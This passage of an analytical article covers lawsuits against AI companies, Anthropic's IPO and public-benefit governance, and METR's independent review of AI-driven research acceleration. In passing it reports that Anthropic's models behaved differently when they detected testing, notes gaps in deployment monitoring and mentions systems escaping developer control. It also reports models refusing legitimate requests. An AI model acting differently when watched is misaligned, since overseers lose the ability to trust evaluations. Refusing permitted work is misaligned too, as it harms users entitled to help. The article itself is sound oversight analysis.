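Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They too rely on the unfair competition law, and they argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

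- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Unlike Bonta, who says OpenAI's reassurances were false, the nonprofits say the companies' warnings are true. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. It cites Musk, as head of SpaceX, for comparing AI development to "summoning the demon".

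These statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are weaker evidence that any of the five practices is illegal. An executive who gives a one-in-four chance of disaster may also believe that stopping would be worse, for example because a less careful company would go ahead. That estimate is also a guess that no court can check. The nonprofits' accounts of actual break-ins are easier to test, but remedying those incidents would require much less than a ban on all new models.

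Unlike Bonta, private groups suing under the unfair competition law must also show that the practices cost them money or property. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from AI, as ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported. If a court rejects that argument, the case could end, like Musk's, without a decision on the main allegations.

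Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business are defending themselves against claims that they are moving too fast, and a separate lawsuit accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development down.

### Why vague promises are safer to make

| | Musk | California | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff must prove | OpenAI accepted his gifts for a specific purpose, then broke the trust, and he sued in time | OpenAI misled the public, or its conduct endangered the community | The companies' practices are unlawful or unfair and cost the plaintiffs money or property |
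| Statements at issue | Private messages about the nonprofit | Public assurances about monitoring and testing | Public warnings about AI |
| Position in early December 2026 | Dismissed as too late; appeal announced | Pending | Pending |

A charity that wants to avoid suits like Musk's has a reason to describe its mission vaguely. A donor can try to enforce promises to publish research and never have shareholders, but has almost nothing to enforce in a promise to benefit humanity. OpenAI defended itself partly by arguing that Musk's gifts were not specific enough to create a trust. Microsoft's income depended on how its contracts with OpenAI defined AGI, which shows why a business partner would want precise wording.

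A vague mission gives much less protection against a case like California's. A statement that OpenAI tests models under constant oversight is either accurate or misleading, however broadly the company describes its purpose. But a company could respond by making its safety statements vague as well. Courts often treat a phrase such as "we take safety seriously" as sales talk that nobody would rely on, so a company that says only that is harder to sue than one that describes its safeguards. The nonprofits' case also gives companies a reason to stop warning people about danger. If executives followed both incentives, the public would know less about AI, even if the companies' conduct stayed the same.

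Legal claims about a company's conduct limit this problem, because a company cannot avoid liability for breaking into someone's computers by keeping quiet about its safeguards. Laws that require companies to publish specific safety information would also help. Neither these claims nor such laws would enforce the rest of the mission, such as making the benefits of AI widely affordable.

Donors can guard against vague promises by putting conditions in writing before they pay. The conditions can require regular reports and give donors a right to sue or go to arbitration if the charity breaks them. Small donors seldom have enough influence to get such terms. Musk did in 2015, when Altman was asking him for $30 million, but he had much less influence by the time Microsoft was investing billions.

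## Anthropic: a public benefit that the company measures itself

Anthropic develops the Claude AI models. Its charter commits it to "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Like other public benefit corporations (PBCs), Anthropic must tell shareholders how well it is meeting this commitment, but its board chooses the standards. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that experts think this gives the company wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

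### What would count as success

Anthropic could be "responsible" without "long-term benefit" following, because the first term describes its own conduct and the second describes what happens to everyone else. A rival could cause a disaster however careful a company is, and a careless company could avoid one by luck.

Revenue is the easiest result to count. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Customers would not pay that much for something useless, so revenue is some evidence of benefit. But it does not measure the effects on people who are not customers. If a bank uses Claude to save $1 million and a fraudster uses it to steal $1 million from pensioners, Anthropic earns money from both.

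Market share is an unreliable measure of Anthropic's public benefit. A larger share might give the company more influence over the industry, but its share would also rise if a more careful rival went out of business, or if Anthropic won customers by removing safeguards they found annoying. Model capability is an unreliable measure too, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them.

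The absence of a disaster is closer to the mission, but over a few years it is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one company's practices carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and another's carry a 5 per cent chance. The first has a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, and the second has a 77 per cent chance. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely at the safer company, so they give an outsider very little evidence about which company is safer.

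To know whether humanity is better off because of Anthropic, one would also have to know how AI would have developed without it. Its researchers might have made another laboratory safer, or one fewer company might have been competing to develop AI, but nobody can observe either outcome.

Narrower effects are easier to see. In 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety tests to how capable its models are, and two rivals adopted similar policies within months (Gadinis, 2026). This is good evidence of influence, although a company can adopt a policy without following it.

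### Whether making money serves the mission

Anthropic responds to the charge that it is just another technology company by arguing that commercial success helps its mission. Research on the safety of powerful models requires powerful models, which cost billions of dollars to build. A company with leading models and many customers can also set an example that rivals feel pressure to follow, and governments are more likely to listen to it when they write rules.

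The argument is plausible, and the spread of scaling policies supports it, but it can justify almost any commercial decision. An earlier release, a larger data centre or a looser safeguard would each bring in money to pay for research and influence. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could make much the same argument, since a higher share price gives them more to spend on medicine.

Testing the argument in a particular case requires estimates of both the benefit and the harm. Suppose a product would earn $1 billion but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that cost society $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million. If Anthropic spent a tenth of the income on safety research, the research would have to prevent a dollar of harm for every dollar spent to offset the risk. It might well do so, but a company that never makes the estimate can use the argument to justify every release.

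Critics look instead at what Anthropic does when caution costs it money. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points to a report that Anthropic published in June, three days after it began the process of listing its shares. In it, Anthropic said the world should keep the option of slowing AI development, but that it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic treats slowing down as something for the whole industry to do.

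Defenders of this position argue that a company that stopped alone would lose its customers and influence to less careful rivals. That may be true, but every laboratory that believes it is the most careful can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

Some of Anthropic's decisions seem to have put it at a disadvantage. Gadinis mentions its pledge to keep Claude free of advertising and its clash with the US government over its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He also explains that such decisions may be profitable, because Anthropic's largest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drug makers, which want a supplier they can trust. A company that relies on advertising, by contrast, needs a chatbot that keeps people talking. Caution that is also good for business is poor evidence that Anthropic would put its mission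 first if the two conflicted.

Anthropic's spending plans make such a conflict more likely. By Mowshowitz's count, it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to burn through billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market while asking investors for patience. Mowshowitz reads the accounts more favourably, since the company generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026 and had $131 billion in hand. But even he thinks it will need more computing power than it has ordered, and it cannot afford the existing orders or new ones unless revenue keeps growing fast.

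### The revenue Anthropic says it gave up

In the letter that opens the prospectus, the founders say they held back the company's most capable model until they had satisfactory safeguards. Gadinis quotes their claim that this meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". If the claim is true, it is the best evidence so far that Anthropic will put its mission ahead of sales.

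The model was Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at breaking into software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure important systems before attackers had a similar model. Fortune (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the partners, and suggested that the arrangement had brought Anthropic closer to some of them. It also reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion, after apparently rising by 58 per cent in March.

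Revenue might have grown faster still if everyone could have bought Mythos, so fast growth does not refute the founders. But because revenue grew, the sacrifice will not appear as a fall in the accounts, and an outsider would have to estimate it. Suppose a general release would have brought in $2 billion over two months. If $800 million of that would have replaced spending on Anthropic's older models, and the selected partners paid $300 million for access, the company gave up $900 million. If it had no spare computers to run Mythos for more customers, it gave up little or nothing.

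Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing three kinds of record:

- the sales forecasts it made before it decided to hold the model back
- how much computing capacity it had available at the time
- contracts that it lost to competitors during the delay

Forecasts from before the decision would be the most useful, since a company about to sell shares on its reputation for caution has a reason to overestimate its sacrifices in hindsight. Later sales are a poorer guide. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale in June, and Mowshowitz described its adoption as relatively low in *Anthropic Risk Report*. That suggests a smaller loss, but Fable's safeguards irritated some customers, so an unrestricted version might have sold better.

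Even a proven loss of $900 million would show only that Anthropic was willing to pay for caution. The public benefit depends on how many serious flaws the partners found and fixed before attackers could exploit them, which can be counted at least roughly, and on whether the restrictions held. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement through a contractor for an outside supplier.

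By September Anthropic was loosening its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that customers had complained that models refused legitimate requests. Anthropic said its new versions would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biological questions, and about 60 per cent less often in some users' cybersecurity work.

The percentages cannot show whether this change is an improvement or a retreat. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 90 of them by mistake. An 85 per cent cut leaves 15 interventions. If those include all ten dangerous requests, the change helps patients and researchers and harms nobody. If they include only two, eight dangerous requests now get through. To judge the change, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests the new safeguards miss, and customers have no reason to ask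 for that number.

### Who decides whether the mission comes first

Being a PBC permits Anthropic's directors to put safety ahead of profit, but as Anthropic itself explains, it does not make them accountable to anyone for doing so. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect some of its directors. The share classes in the prospectus divide power from profit:

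| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes Class T directors | None |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

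*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's original design. The trust had five voting trustees and, unusually, existed to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit named people. It would choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, rising to three as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising targets. The trustees' power therefore grew partly because investors put in more money. The trustees were also entitled to advance notice of some important decisions.

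The board apparently now has seven seats. The LTBT fills three, the other shareholders elect three, and they choose the seventh director jointly. According to the prospectus, Class T directors make up a majority of the board, which can be true only if the seventh director counts as one. The seventh director could have the deciding vote in a dispute between safety and sales.

Public investors have little say over the other three seats because the founders' Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that together with the employees they can overrule the LTBT. If enough founders leave, control passes to the trustees. He regards the LTBT as a good governance body but not a body for AI safety.

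This structure protects Anthropic well against shareholders who want it to cut corners. Gadinis told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer, and the founders could probably block it anyway. The structure gives much less protection if the founders are wrong. They are judging the company they built against a mission they wrote, and most of their wealth is presumably in its shares. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of that wealth, but people who plan to donate their money can want a high share price as much as people who plan to keep it.

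The trustees are better placed to be impartial, since they gain nothing when the share price rises. Their main power is to choose directors, and Anthropic says they also advise the board and management on the benefits and risks of AI. Neither role gives them a way to recognise success, so a trustee who suspected the company of drifting from its purpose would have no agreed result to cite as evidence. Fried and Reiter's worry that guardians can fail their own mission applies here, because nobody could easily show that the trustees had failed.

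*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, published in July, examined whether Anthropic's scaling policy, customers, computing suppliers, public shareholders or the LTBT might make it delay its next training run. It concluded that the first four had already failed or had never had the means to do so, which left only the LTBT's trustees.

### What the prospectus warns investors about

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic calls its governance "novel" and refers investors to the risks arising from it. Mowshowitz reports that the company also warns of lawsuits and regulation. Listing has made it much easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balanced profit and mission, because they now need to own only $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Directors would still have the strong legal protection that defeated MPower's shareholders.

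Gadinis lists three warnings about the limits of what Anthropic can see, and these matter most for measuring its mission. Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested, its monitoring does not cover every place where customers use them, and it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Anthropic could therefore sincerely report that all was well and be mistaken.

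Gadinis divides the work of a company that regulates itself into making rules, applying them to decisions and monitoring the results. He thinks Anthropic leads the industry on rules and has explained its decisions clearly, but is weak on monitoring. Part of his reason is that in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew of the failure long before outsiders did, and companies that discover a failure often prefer to hide it.

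Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She expects competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, to tempt American companies to reconsider their safeguards. She also doubts that people in Silicon Valley are good judges of public benefit, because many of them sincerely believe that whatever they do is good for humanity. This objection to self-assessment is stronger than a charge of bad faith, because choosing honest founders would not answer it.

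Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to find out whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority if the company missed a revenue target.

### The first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering that raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares had sold for $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97 on a day when American share indexes fell to their lowest level in seven months (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

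Between the opening and the close, Anthropic lost about $260 billion of market value. Its safeguards, research and effect on humanity cannot have changed by a comparable amount in those hours. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors would pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose. Some may have done so, but the rise from the offer price weakens that prediction, because it shows that others were willing to pay a great deal.

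The value of one of Anthropic's own promises now depends on its share price. It has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which would have been worth about $87 billion at the first day's close. This is a smaller version of the OpenAI Foundation's problem, because a costly safety decision would also reduce the fund's value. The pledge is easy to verify, but the tests that Kreps and Sharma proposed will take longer because Anthropic has not yet completed a full quarter as a listed company.

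### METR's check on the speed of research

Outsiders have made more progress on the narrower question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's scaling policy treats a large speed-up as a warning sign, because AI systems that improve AI could advance too quickly for people to control them. Jared Kaplan's December proposal for limiting AI progress also included tracking this speed-up alongside perplexity.

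The evaluator METR has examined Anthropic's account several times. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before AI was doing all of it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that a third party run such surveys and report the results.

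METR's next investigation was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

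METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's internal index of capability, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the two figures might differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

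### A threshold at two

The exact figure matters because the scaling policy contains a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is crossed when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

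In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

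The public statement was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish the two numbers, so the evidence did not support any reassurance that readers took from the wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had therefore understated the acceleration, though the review agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

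The definition leaves further room for judgement. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times its old level. Whether that is enough depends on how strictly Anthropic reads the second condition. The result also depends on which starting rate is used. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, 2 of them thanks to early AI tools, and now rises by 19, the new rate is 1.9 times the old one but about 2.4 times what people achieved without AI.

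Anthropic also has reasons to want the measured speed-up to be both higher and lower. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A speed-up is therefore progress for the business, but the company's safety policy treats it as a sign of danger. These conflicting incentives make an outside measurement especially valuable.

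In early November Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have influenced the timing, but the earlier wording suggests that Anthropic was already close to saying so. Declaring this nine days before a record share sale counts in Anthropic's favour, although investors who hoped for fast progress may have welcomed the news.

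### Evidence that the public cannot see

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a serious reason, because publishing the details could increase the danger METR was trying to measure if they helped rivals build more capable models sooner. But the details are also trade secrets, and the public cannot tell which motive was stronger. METR reduced this problem by insisting on the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, much of the hidden evidence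 was ambiguous, and other researchers might have interpreted it differently.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions in return. He also backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report. Members of Congress could then check METR's reasoning without publishing the secrets, and outside scrutiny would no longer depend entirely on Anthropic's consent.

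The terms have varied between reviews. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions. The METR reviewers called the review "relatively lightweight" because they had seen only the company's internal report, not the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

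Checks of this kind can establish a good deal about conduct, including whether a public statement matches the internal version, whether the company applies its own thresholds and whether it hands over inconvenient data. Anthropic's record on these questions is mixed. It gave METR access, and METR found wording that was too reassuring. An outsider would have found it hard to discover either the wording or the private estimate behind it.

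METR did not set out to answer whether faster research benefits humanity. Doubling the pace of research might bring new medicines years earlier, but it might also leave less time to make AI safe. Suppose safety researchers need four years to solve a problem that will become dangerous in six. If AI development moves twice as fast, the problem will become dangerous in three years, and they will be too late unless their own work speeds up by at least a third. Whether faster research is beneficial depends on which kinds of research AI accelerates most, and a single figure for capability does not separate them.

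The LTBT could ask for more direct evidence of whether Anthropic is achieving its mission. Its trustees can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but Mowshowitz noted in August that they had not done so for that month's report. An evaluator working for them could compare progress in safety research with progress in capability, count the flaws that Mythos helped to repair, and examine the forecasts behind the founders' claim about lost revenue. The trustees would then have evidence besides the company's own account when they next chose a director.
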